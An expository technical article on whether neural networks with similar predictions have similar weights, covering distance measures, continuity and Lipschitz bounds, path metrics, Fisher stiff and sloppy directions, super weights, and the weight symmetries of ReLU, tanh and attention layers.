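# Do models that predict alike have similar weights, and when does similarity of weights tell us about behaviour?

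## Weights, predictions and what "similar in the limit" means

A neural network is a mathematical model that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a prediction. Its predictions depend on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps until the predictions fit a collection of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the network's output for every possible input.

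Two networks can have similar weights, similar predictions, or both, and it isn't obvious how far one kind of similarity implies the other. Some people want to infer behaviour from weights. If a model's weights have barely changed since the last round of tests, they hope its behaviour has barely changed either. Others want to infer internal similarity from behaviour, because they think two systems that give similar answers probably work in similar ways.

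### From weights to a function

Weights produce a function only when they are put into an architecture, the fixed plan that sets the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the connections between units, and the activation function (a simple nonlinear rule) that the hidden units apply. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) uses "network" for the weights alone and "realisation" for the function they produce. Most people use "network" or "model" for both, which causes confusion only when asking how the weights and the function are related.

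The recipe for getting from weights to function is short. Each layer ℓ has a matrix A_ℓ of connection weights and a vector b_ℓ of biases, which are numbers that shift a unit's input up or down. (Biases count as weights too.) A hidden layer multiplies the output of the previous layer by its matrix, adds its biases and applies the activation function ρ to every entry:

x_ℓ = ρ(A_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ)

The last layer multiplies and adds but does not apply ρ. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has seven numbers to set: two weights into the hidden units, two biases on those units, two weights from them to the output, and a final bias.

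The realisation map takes a model's complete list of weights, θ, to the function f(θ) that those weights produce. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) calls it the "parameter-function map", but there the function is only the record of the model's outputs on the items of some dataset, whereas Petersen's group work with functions on a whole region of inputs. Two models can give the same outputs on a dataset and different outputs in the region around it, so a claim that they compute the same function is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

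The smallest useful example has one hidden unit and no biases. Its input x is a single number, its weights are u and v, and it computes

v·max(0, u·x)

The activation function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With (u, v) = (2, 3) and an input of 5, the unit computes 2·5 = 10, keeps it because it is positive, and multiplies it by 3 to give 30. For the same input, (3, 2) gives 15 and then 30, and (200, 0.03) gives 1000 and then 30. For negative inputs, all three settings give 0. All three therefore compute the function 6·max(0, x), and no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

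*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) studies the same model with different letters. Multiplying u by any positive number α and dividing v by α leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). The weights (2, 3) become (3, 2) when α = 1.5 and (200, 0.03) when α = 100. The weights that give 6·max(0, x) are therefore all the points on the curve u·v = 6 with u positive. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls the set of all weight settings for one function a functional equivalence class. Larger networks also have such classes, since one can rescale and reorder their hidden units without changing the function.

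The differences along the curve can matter even though the predictions are identical. Pal and Rai are concerned with a standard method for estimating how uncertain a trained network should be. In the one-unit model, the method's result depends on u² + v², which is 13 at (2, 3) and about 40,000 at (200, 0.03). The same predictor therefore gets different error bars depending on which weight setting training reached.

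### Measuring how close two models are

"Close" needs a number attached to it, and the literature uses several.

**Weight distance** compares two lists of weights entry by entry. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) uses the largest difference between matching entries, which puts (2, 3) and (3, 2) at distance 1. Another option is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is about 1.41 for the same pair. For a given architecture, a sequence of weights that converges under one distance also converges under the other, but the two distances can differ greatly in size. If two models have a billion weights each and every weight differs by 0.001, the largest difference is 0.001 and the straight-line distance is about 32. Neither distance makes sense for models with different architectures, because their weights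 have no matching entries.

**Uniform distance** is the largest gap between two models' outputs over all inputs in a stated region. For example, the weights (2, 3) give 6·max(0, x) and the weights (2, 3.1) give 6.2·max(0, x). The largest gap between these functions is 0.2 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 2 for inputs between −10 and 10. The definition has to include a region because the gap grows without limit over all real numbers.

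**Average distance** weighs inputs by how often they occur. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, square the gap between the outputs, average over the distribution of inputs and take the root:

‖f − g‖ = √( E |f(x) − g(x)|² )

If every input between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the two functions just mentioned are about 0.08 apart. Nobody can run a model on every image or sentence, but a sample is enough to estimate the distance. In experiments with image classifiers, Benjamin and his co-authors found that a few hundred examples usually put the estimate within a few percent. This measure makes the space of functions fairly easy to work in. They remark that earlier researchers had mostly studied weights because they did not consider that space tractable.

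Averaging over inputs makes rare disagreements nearly vanish. Suppose two models differ by 1 on one input in ten thousand and agree exactly on the rest. Their uniform distance is 1, but their root-mean-square distance is 0.01, and a sample of a few hundred inputs would most likely show no difference. An average distance is therefore adequate for comparing typical performance, but not for ruling out a single catastrophic answer.

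**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** applies when predictions are probabilities. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is the sum of p·ln(p/q), which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over p. If one model gives two outcomes 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence of the second from the first is about 0.37. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, but it is zero exactly when the distributions are the same. To compare two models, one also averages it over inputs.

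The difference between two models' outputs also depends on which output is measured. A classifier computes a raw score for each answer, then converts the scores into probabilities using a function called softmax. Its final answer is the most likely one. Suppose two models both score "no" at 0, but one scores "yes" at 10 and the other at 20. Their raw scores for "yes" differ by 10, their probabilities of "yes" differ by less than 0.0001, and their answers are the same. Benjamin and colleagues measured outputs after the softmax, so each output lay between 0 and 1. Measuring raw scores on the same networks could show much larger gaps without contradicting their results.

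The one-unit model makes it easy to set these measures side by side. Inputs here run from −1 to 1, all equally likely.

| Weights compared | Weight distance | Uniform distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) and (200, 0.03) | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) and (2, 3.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| (200, 0.03) and (200, 0.13) | 0.1 | 20 | 8.2 |

The last two rows have the same weight distance, but their effects on the output differ by a factor of a hundred. A weight distance is not easy to interpret without knowing where in weight space the two models are.

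### What "in the limit" can mean

People who say that two models become similar "in the limit" may have quite different processes in mind.

Often they mean a sequence of models. Fix an architecture and take weights θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, perhaps the snapshots of one training run, perhaps settings that a mathematician has constructed for the purpose. The weights (2 + 1/n, 3) approach (2, 3) as n grows, and their function, (6 + 3/n)·max(0, x), approaches 6·max(0, x). The weights (2n, 3/n) form another sequence. Their function is 6·max(0, x) at every step while the first weight grows without bound. (The setting (200, 0.03) is its hundredth member.)

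"In the limit" may also mean with ever more training data. Petersen and colleagues describe one version of this. The architecture stays fixed, and the network is trained on N examples drawn independently from one source, so that it comes close to the lowest average squared error the architecture can reach on those examples. Then N goes to infinity. Because the examples are random, the resulting weights are too, so any statement about where they end up has to be about probabilities. The set-up is realistic in at least one field, the use of networks to solve differential equations, because training can generate fresh examples for as long as it runs.

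More data can determine the function without determining the weights. Suppose the true rule is 6·max(0, x) and the examples have no noise. To fit a single example with a positive input, the one-unit model must have u positive and u·v = 6. This fully determines the function, but more examples would not favour the weights (2, 3) over (3, 2).

Theorists also study the limit of ever larger networks, because very large systems are sometimes simpler to describe than medium-sized ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of infinite width, where the number of units in each hidden layer grows without end. The theory then tracks the population of units as a whole, for instance as a probability distribution, instead of individual weights. The form of the limit depends on how fast one shrinks the starting weights as the layers widen.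 In the "lazy" regime, training changes each weight negligibly, but the changes add up to a substantial change in the function. In the "rich" regime, which comes from scaling down the last layer more strongly, the weights have to move further, and the network's internal activity changes along with them.

Negligible differences between weights can add up to a large difference in output. Suppose two models each have n hidden units that all compute max(0, x), and each model outputs a weighted sum of its units. If one model gives every unit a weight of 0 and the other gives every unit a weight of 1/n, the largest difference between matching weights is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. But the outputs are 0 and max(0, x), which differ by 1 at x = 1 for every n. This cannot happen in a sequence of models with a fixed number of units and weights that converge, so it matters which limit a theorem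 is about. Besides growing width, Simon and colleagues discuss growing depth, training time and batch size (the number of examples per training step), and step sizes that shrink to zero.

### The two questions

For a sequence of models with the same architecture, we write θₙ → θ when the distance between the weights θₙ and θ goes to zero, and f(θₙ) → f(θ) when the distance between their functions goes to zero. The distance between functions is usually the uniform distance on a bounded region. The relation between weights and predictions then comes down to whether each kind of convergence implies the other.

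- Does θₙ → θ give f(θₙ) → f(θ)?
- Does f(θₙ) → f(θ) give θₙ → θ?

Requiring models with similar predictions to have similar weights is too strict, because many different weights can give the same function. For example, the weights (2n, 3/n) give the same predictions as (2, 3) for every n, but move further from (2, 3) as n grows. Berner and colleagues allow for this by asking whether, when two functions are close, one of them can be produced by some weights near the given weights of the other. This is possible for (2, 3) and the function 6.2·max(0, x), because the weights (2, 3.1) produce that function and are only 0.1 away from (2, 3), even though the distant weights (200, 0.031) produce it too.

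They call a set of weights inverse stable, a term they take from Petersen's group, if there are positive constants s and α such that, for every θ in the set, any function in the set at distance d from f(θ) has some weights within s·d^α of θ. With s = 4 and α = 1/2, for example, a function 0.01 away from f(θ) would have some weights within 0.4 of θ. The definition doesn't specify which weights to include in the set or how to measure the distance between functions, and a set may be inverse stable under one distance but not another.

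## Why converging weights give converging predictions, and how strong the guarantee is

When the weights of a sequence of models converge, their predictions converge too, under conditions that nearly all networks in use meet. Petersen and colleagues prove that the realisation map, which takes weights θ to the function f(θ) that the network computes, is continuous, so θₙ → θ implies f(θₙ) → f(θ). But continuity gives no rate of convergence, so we may learn very little from the result about two particular models whose weights are merely close.

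### The argument and its premises

The argument needs three premises.

1. All the models have the same architecture, with a finite number of layers and units.
2. The activation function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.
3. The inputs come from a bounded region.

Now go through the network one layer at a time. Let one model have matrix A and biases b in some layer, and let the other have A′ and b′. Suppose the layer before it produces nearly equal vectors, x and x′, in the two models. Before the activation function, the gap between them is

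A′x′ + b′ − (Ax + b) = A′(x′ − x) + (A′ − A)x + (b′ − b)

The first term is small because x′ is close to x, and the third because the biases are close. The second is small because the matrices are close and the bounded inputs keep x from being very large. The activation function then acts on numbers in a bounded range. On such a range, if the gap between two inputs to a continuous function shrinks to zero, so does the gap between its outputs. This layer's outputs are therefore nearly equal as well. Both models start from the same input, so the gap starts at zero, and it is still small after finitely many layers.

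This reasoning depends little on the type of layer. The usual operations in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are continuous in both weights and inputs, so the same reasoning covers texts up to any given length. A network that makes a hard choice about which of several sub-networks receives each input has a discontinuity, so it loses the guarantee at inputs where the choice is tied.

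Each premise is necessary. If the architecture can grow, small differences can accumulate across a widening layer, as in the previous section, or through added depth. For example, two models might each have n layers of one ReLU unit, with every weight set to 1 in the first model and to 1 + 1/n in the second. For a positive input x, the first model outputs x and the second outputs (1 + 1/n)ⁿ·x, which approaches 2.718x as n grows. Corresponding weights differ by only 1/n, but the gap between the outputs at x = 1 approaches about 1.7.

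If the activation function has a jump, convergence can fail on every input. For example, a step function might output 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. A unit with an input weight of 0 and a bias of −1/n then outputs 0 for every input, while the same unit with a bias of 0 outputs 1. As n grows, the biases converge but the outputs stay 1 apart, so even the average distance between outputs doesn't shrink. Jumps are rare inside real networks, because the ten common activation functions that Petersen's group list are all continuous. A jump does occur at the output when software turns a model's probabilities into a single answer.

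Unbounded inputs weaken the guarantee less. The uniform distance between (6 + 3/n)·max(0, x) and 6·max(0, x) over all real numbers is infinite for every n, but the first function still converges to the second at each input, and therefore on any finite test set.

### How close is close enough

Continuity means that, for any tolerance on the outputs, some weight distance is small enough to keep the outputs within that tolerance. That distance might be very small. If the activation function were √|z|, raising a bias from zero to one millionth could change the unit's output by one thousandth.

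A more useful guarantee needs a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output never changes by more than a fixed constant times the change in its input. For the ReLU the constant is 1. All ten functions on Petersen's list have this property, but √|z| doesn't, because it is infinitely steep at zero. If the activation function is Lipschitz and the size of the weights is capped, the whole network is Lipschitz in its weights, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how big the constant is.

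Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, quote an earlier bound for plain ReLU networks. Write f(θ, x) for the output that weights θ give on input x. For a network with one output, the bound is

|f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)| ≤ (W‖x‖ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · ‖θ − θ′‖

- ‖θ − θ′‖ is the weight distance, the largest difference between matching weights.
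- ‖x‖ is the largest entry of the input, ignoring signs.
- W is the number of units in the widest layer.
- L is the number of layers.
- R is a number, at least 1, that caps how much any weight matrix in either model can enlarge a vector. If R = 2, no matrix turns a vector whose largest entry is 1 into one whose largest entry is above 2.

For a network of moderate size, with W = 1000, L = 10, R = 2 and ‖x‖ = 1, the constant is 1001 · 1000 · 100 · 512, or about 5×10¹⁰. If no weight changes by more than 10⁻⁶, the bound limits the change in output to about 51,000.

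This bound is looser than one that ignores how close the weights are. If the network has no biases, each of its ten layers can at most double the largest entry, so the output lies between −1,024 and 1,024. The outputs of any two such networks therefore differ by at most 2,048, whatever their weights. For the bound to guarantee that the output changes by less than 0.01, the weights would have to agree to within about 2×10⁻¹³, which is finer than the usual 32-bit number format can record for weights near 1.

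The bound is so large partly because the network is deep. A change in the first layer passes through nine more layers, and each could double it, which would multiply it by 2⁹, or 512. The remaining factor of about 10⁸ allows for thousands of tiny shifts that all push the output the same way. The bound has to hold for the worst network, input and shift at once, whereas in a trained network many shifts would cancel and most layers wouldn't stretch every vector by the maximum. Gonon's group reduce the constant by a factor of about ten in this example (for models whose weights agree in sign), but this still leaves the bound above the trivial limit of 2,048.

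The same weight distance can also have very different effects at different settings of the one-unit model v·max(0, u·x), as the table in the previous section showed. If u rises by 0.01 and v falls by 0.01, the slope goes from 6 to 6.0099 at (u, v) = (2, 3), but from 6 to 4.0002 at (200, 0.03), because u multiplies any change in v by 200.

A bound based on weight distance has to allow for the lopsided setting, so its value depends on which of many equivalent settings training happened to reach. Gonon and co-authors point out that rescaling one of the models can increase the weight distance without limit while the difference between the functions stays the same.

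### Measuring change along paths

One remedy is to compare quantities that rescaling doesn't change. A path is a route through the network from an input to an output, and its product is all the weights along it multiplied together. Biases also have paths, which start at the unit where the bias enters. The path-lifting, Φ(θ), is the list of all these products. The path metric, ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between matching products in two models.

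The one-unit model has a single path, with product u·v. This product is 6 at both (2, 3) and (200, 0.03), so their path distance is zero. The shifts in the previous example have path distances of 0.0099 and 1.9998, equal to the changes in slope. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) treats the same unit with a bias. In the notation used here, the unit computes v·max(0, u·x + b) and has two products, u·v and b·v. These products are 6 and 3 both when u = 2, b = 1 and v = 3 and when u = 200, b = 100 and v = 0.03.

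With this metric the bound becomes

|f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)| ≤ max(‖x‖, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

as long as no weight is positive in one model and negative in the other. Width and depth no longer appear in the constant. For every architecture there are also weights and inputs that make the two sides equal.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network's output is a sum over paths. A path contributes its product times the input at its start if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. (For a bias path, the input counts as 1.) If the same units are active in both models, only the products can differ, and the bound follows directly. To handle units that switch on or off, Gonon and colleagues change the weights gradually from θ to θ′, keeping every sign fixed. For a given input, the active units change only finitely many times along the way, and the output doesn't jump when they do. Each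 path product only increases or only decreases, so the sizes of its changes over the separate stretches add up to the size of its total change.

The guarantee fails without the condition on signs. The weights (1, 1) give the function max(0, x), and the weights (−1, −1) give −max(0, −x). Both have a path product of 1, so the path distance between them is zero, but at x = 1 their outputs are 1 and 0.

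Some common operations meet the condition automatically. Pruning sets weights to zero, rounding either preserves a sign or gives zero, and a small enough training step flips no signs. How small the step must be depends on the smallest weight, which is likely to be tiny in a network with millions of weights. Two separately trained models will almost certainly fail the condition.

The path metric is also hard to compute. ResNet18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, has around 10⁵³ paths, according to Lebeurrier's team. But if every weight in the second model is either unchanged or closer to zero, as after pruning, the metric equals the difference between the two models' sums of absolute path products. Each sum takes a single pass through the network, which took about 15 milliseconds for ResNet18. For other pairs of models, this difference is only a lower limit on the path metric,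 so it can't be used as a guarantee.

Gonon's group also used path products to decide which weights to prune. They trained a ResNet18, removed between 10% and 80% of its weights, and retrained the rest. Accuracy was the same whether they removed the weights with the smallest path contributions or the smallest weights. When they first applied random rescalings that left the function unchanged, pruning by weight size removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while pruning by path contribution was unaffected. This is good evidence that path products are a sensible way to measure changes in weights, but it doesn't show that the bound is tight for trained networks, and it probably isn't. For example, if two units are active on the same inputs and their path products change from 6 and 4 to 6.1 and 3.9, the function stays the same but the path distance is 0.2.

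The theorem covers most standard components of image classifiers, but it excludes attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together, so the output isn't a sum over paths that are either on or off. The bound therefore doesn't apply to language models, although they are still continuous in their weights.

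### Stiff and sloppy directions

A worst-case bound has to allow for every possible shift. If we know the model and the shift is small, we can instead estimate the effect of that particular shift. Let δ be the list of changes to the weights of a model that outputs probabilities. Then the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) derives this by expanding the divergence around the original weights. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and is never negative, so it is flat at that point and curves upwards around it. Halving a small shift therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter.

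F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. The log-probability of an outcome has a derivative with respect to each weight. The entry for two weights is the product of their derivatives, averaged over inputs and over outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes F as a measure of how sharply the predictions respond when the weights change.

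Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then F is a single number, p(1 − p). At θ = 0, p is 0.5 and F is 0.25, so a step of 0.1 in θ gives a KL divergence of about ½ · 0.25 · 0.01 = 0.00125 between the old and new predictions. At θ = 10, where p is 0.99995, the same step gives a divergence of about 0.0000002.

With many weights, how far the predictions diverge depends on the direction in which the weights move. F has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Moving the weights a distance s along a direction with eigenvalue λ produces a divergence of ½λs². A step of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5 where the eigenvalue is 100, and 0.0000005 where it is 0.0001. The larger value is roughly the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads nine times in ten, while the smaller one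 would be almost impossible to detect. Researchers call directions with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small eigenvalues sloppy.

The difference is enough to explain why a worst-case bound can be so pessimistic. Suppose a model has a million weights, with an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 0.0001 in all the others. The average eigenvalue is 0.0002, so a step of 0.1 in a random direction has an average effect of about 0.000001, compared with 0.5 in the direction with eigenvalue 100. Unlike random steps, training steps tend to follow directions that change the output, so a small fine-tuning update can change behaviour a lot.

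The one-unit model has a stiff direction and a direction in which its predictions don't change. Suppose its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and inputs from −1 to 1 are equally likely. The eigenvalues of F are then (u² + v²)/6 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve where u·v is constant. The other eigenvalue is about 2.2 at (2, 3) and about 6,700 at (200, 0.03).

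This explains the results of the two shifts considered earlier. At (2, 3), raising u by 0.01 and lowering v by 0.01 moves the weights mostly along the curve, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.000008. At (200, 0.03), where the curve runs almost parallel to the u axis, the same move crosses the curve at about 45 degrees, and the divergence is 0.33. Stiffness is therefore a property of a weight setting, and two models with identical predictions can have quite different stiff directions.

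A large move along a direction with a zero eigenvalue can still change the model's predictions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) says only that such directions have no "first-order" distinguishability. In the one-unit model, every entry of F is zero at (0, 0), because changing either weight alone has no effect. But changing both weights to 1 gives the function max(0, x). The formula is a local approximation and can be badly wrong for large changes in the weights.

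Real models often have a wide range of eigenvalues. *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) describes a range of many orders of magnitude as typical of models with many parameters. The predictions of these models depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) finds sloppy directions in systems as different as fly embryos, crab nerve cells and image classifiers.

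*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to count how many directions matter. The researchers used the counterpart of F for squared differences between outputs to find each trained model's stiffest directions. They then rebuilt the model from those directions alone, adding more until performance recovered. In the first experiment, they trained small "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each extra hidden unit added 21 weights, and the rebuilt model needed about 10.8 more directions. Once the student was wider than the teacher, the rebuilt model needed only 1.7 more directions per extra unit. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the count never levelled off, but it remained a small fraction of the number of weights.

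Matveev and colleagues found that having few important directions doesn't imply that most individual weights are dispensable. In the teacher experiment, simple pruning methods had to keep more and more weights as the student grew, even after the number of important directions had nearly stopped rising. A sloppy direction usually involves many weights changing together, which is different from deleting one of them.

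*Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations* (Anuragine and Jagadeesan, 2026) studied networks that approximate a few elementary mathematical functions, with and without noise in the data. It found large groups of networks that were functionally indistinguishable but geometrically diverse, and in which relatively few directions mattered. These tasks are very simple, and the experiments of Matveev's group were also small. Finding the important directions in a language model with billions of weights is much harder, so the evidence for language models comes mostly from cruder interventions.

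### Removing one weight and rounding the rest

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. Apple's post about the research, *The “Super Weight”*, gives an example from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The model continues a text sensibly before the weight is removed and produces gibberish afterwards.

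Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, also rose by three orders of magnitude. This means the average log-probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 6.9. Accuracy on test questions dropped to the level of guessing.

Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, report a similar collapse after disabling three to ten units, or roughly one hundred-millionth of a model's parameters. They found almost all of these units in the matrices that compress a layer's internal activity back to its usual size, and mostly in the outer layers. They link this to super weights.

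These results show that the proportion of weights that differ between two models is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. They don't show that a shift of one millionth in a super weight would do any harm, because zeroing a weight moves it by its entire value, which may be a large step for that weight even though it is a minute part of the model. A weight's importance also doesn't make it a good place to intervene. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), as its title suggests, casts doubt on training such weights on their own.

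Rounding is almost the opposite intervention, because it changes nearly every weight slightly. To save memory, engineers replace each weight with the nearest of a small number of allowed values, and they often divide the weights into blocks that share one scale. Suppose a block has 16 evenly spaced values. If its weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the values are about 0.013 apart. If the block also contains one unusually large weight, so that the values must cover −3 to 3, they are 0.4 apart. Rounding then turns every small weight into −0.2 or 0.2, preserving only its sign.

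Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding works with much larger blocks if the super weight is preserved and the other outliers are clipped. So a model may tolerate small errors in billions of weights but fail if a single one is removed. We would expect roughly this if most small, haphazard changes fall in sloppy directions, though the observation doesn't depend on the Fisher formula.

### Near-ties in generated text

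Even a tiny change in probabilities can lead to a completely different text. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program chooses one to add to the text. The simplest rule is to choose the most likely token.

Suppose someone asks whether to accept a job offer, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4001 and "No" a probability of 0.3999 as the first word. A slight change in the weights swaps the two numbers. The divergence between the old and new predictions is only about 0.0000001, but the program, which picks the most probable word, now chooses "No". Every later prediction depends on the text so far, so the model goes on to give reasons for declining the offer instead of accepting it.

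The probabilities are still continuous in the weights. The jump comes from picking the most probable token, which violates the second premise of the continuity argument. Longer texts have more choices that could flip. If a small change in weights flips each choice with probability 1 in 500, independently of the others, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens stays exactly the same is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

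Many programs instead draw each token at random according to its probability. Even one model can then produce different texts on two runs, so it makes sense to compare the probabilities that two models give to whole texts. For texts up to a fixed length, these probabilities change continuously with the weights. The divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If the average divergence is 0.0000001 at each step, the total over 1,000 tokens is 0.0001. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event can differ between the models by at most the square root of half the total divergence, or about 0.007 here. For instance, the chance that the answer recommends taking the job can differ by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

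## Different weights that compute exactly the same function

Inferring weights from predictions is harder, because weights as far apart as (2, 3) and (200, 0.03) can give the same function. For some architectures, mathematicians have proved exactly which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. But the proofs exclude networks with redundant parts, and training may well produce such networks.

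### Reordering, rescaling and flipping signs

A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the computed function exactly as it was, whatever the weights were to begin with. The simplest symmetry is to reorder the hidden units. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The network computes

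3·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(4x)

Swapping the units only changes the order of the sum. In the list of weights, though, (3, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 0) trade places, so the weight distance between the two settings is 2. A layer of n units has n! orders, which is 6 for three units, about 3.6 million for ten and about 4×10²⁵⁶⁷ for a thousand. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the layers' counts, because one can reorder each layer separately.

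ReLU networks also allow rescaling, as the one-unit model showed. In a larger network, we can divide all the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, by any positive number and multiply all the weights out of it by the same number without changing the function. Each hidden unit has its own factor, so the equivalent settings form a continuous surface with as many dimensions as there are hidden units.

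Rescaling doesn't work for tanh, because tanh(2z) isn't 2·tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 3·tanh(2x + 1) is the same function as −3·tanh(−2x − 1). Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves its contribution unchanged. Combined with reordering the units, this gives three tanh units 3!·2³ = 48 equivalent settings, and a thousand units about 4×10²⁸⁶⁸. These settings are normally isolated points, so moving gradually from one to another changes the function along the way.

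Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the symmetries of other common components. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount, so one can add the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix without changing the output. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input to a standard spread, which cancels any positive factor on the weights before it. If two layers have no activation function between them, one can multiply the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse. A large network has the symmetries of all its parts.

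### Attention layers

Attention layers have a lot of this last kind of freedom. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position in the text by three matrices, W^Q, W^K and W^V, to get a "query", a "key" and a "value". The score between two positions is the sum of the products of matching entries in one position's query and the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into shares, which the head uses to average the values. A matrix W^O then maps the result to the layer's output.

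No activation function separates W^Q and W^K, so they affect the scores only through their product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If queries and keys were single numbers, the weights 2 and 3 would give the same scores as 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. Similarly, W^V and W^O affect the output only through their product. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which one matrix in each pair can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is adjusted to cancel the change. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged.

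If a head's queries and keys have 64 entries each, an invertible matrix between them has 64² = 4,096 numbers that we can choose. The values give us another 4,096. A layer with 12 such heads and position vectors of length 768 has about 2.36 million attention weights, and we can vary them in 98,304 independent directions, about 4% of the total, without changing the function.

Many current language models have less freedom than this because of how they encode word order. They use rotary encoding, which treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. The rotation sits between W^Q and W^K, so a matrix passed between them cancels only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Tran and colleagues show that this allows only rotating and scaling each pair, which leaves 64 numbers to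 choose instead of 4,096. This restriction does not apply to the values. An older method, sinusoidal encoding, adds a position-dependent vector to the input before the attention layer, so it does not affect the layer's symmetries.

These are nearly always the only symmetries of an attention layer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved this for plain attention, and Tran and colleagues proved it for the rotary version. In both cases, two layers that compute the same function must have the same number of heads and differ only by the changes above, as long as the heads are distinct and their matrices have full rank (no column is a combination of the others). Random weights meet these conditions with probability one. However, the theorems cover one attention layer at a time, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a whole deep model.

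### Redundant units

Some weight settings have many more equivalents than the symmetries provide, because part of the network contributes nothing or duplicates another part. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works this out for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Each unit contributes a·tanh(b·x + c), where a is its outgoing weight, b its incoming weight and c its bias. A setting is reducible if fewer hidden units could compute the same function. This happens in four cases:

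- A unit has a = 0. Its b and c can then take any values.
- A unit has b = 0. It contributes a constant, which the output bias could supply instead.
- Two units have the same b and c. Only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3 and 5 are equivalent to 1000 and −992.
- One unit's b and c are the negatives of another's. Only the difference between their outgoing weights matters.

A redundant unit also connects settings that would otherwise be isolated. Suppose a network contains 3·tanh(2x + 1) and a spare unit with all its weights at zero. We can make the units trade places without changing the function at any point:

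1. Move the spare unit's b and c to 2 and 1. This has no effect, because its a is still 0.
2. Lower the original unit's a from 3 to 0 while raising the spare unit's a from 0 to 3. The two always add up to 3.
3. Move the original unit's b and c to 0.

Using −2, −1 and −3 for the spare unit flips the signs as well. Farrugia-Roberts uses moves like these to prove that all settings equivalent to a reducible one form a single connected set. If the function needs at most half of the available units, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent settings, however large the network is, because the spare units allow most of the moves to happen at the same time.

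Other architectures have similar redundancies. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity*, the cases of zero, constant and duplicate units should carry over to any feed-forward layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that an attention head can be split into two copies that have the same scores and divide the original head's output between them in any proportion. Such copies violate the condition that heads be distinct.

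A ReLU unit can also be dead, meaning its argument is never positive for the inputs in question. For inputs x between −1 and 1, the unit v·max(0, u·x − 2) outputs zero for any v and any u between −2 and 2.

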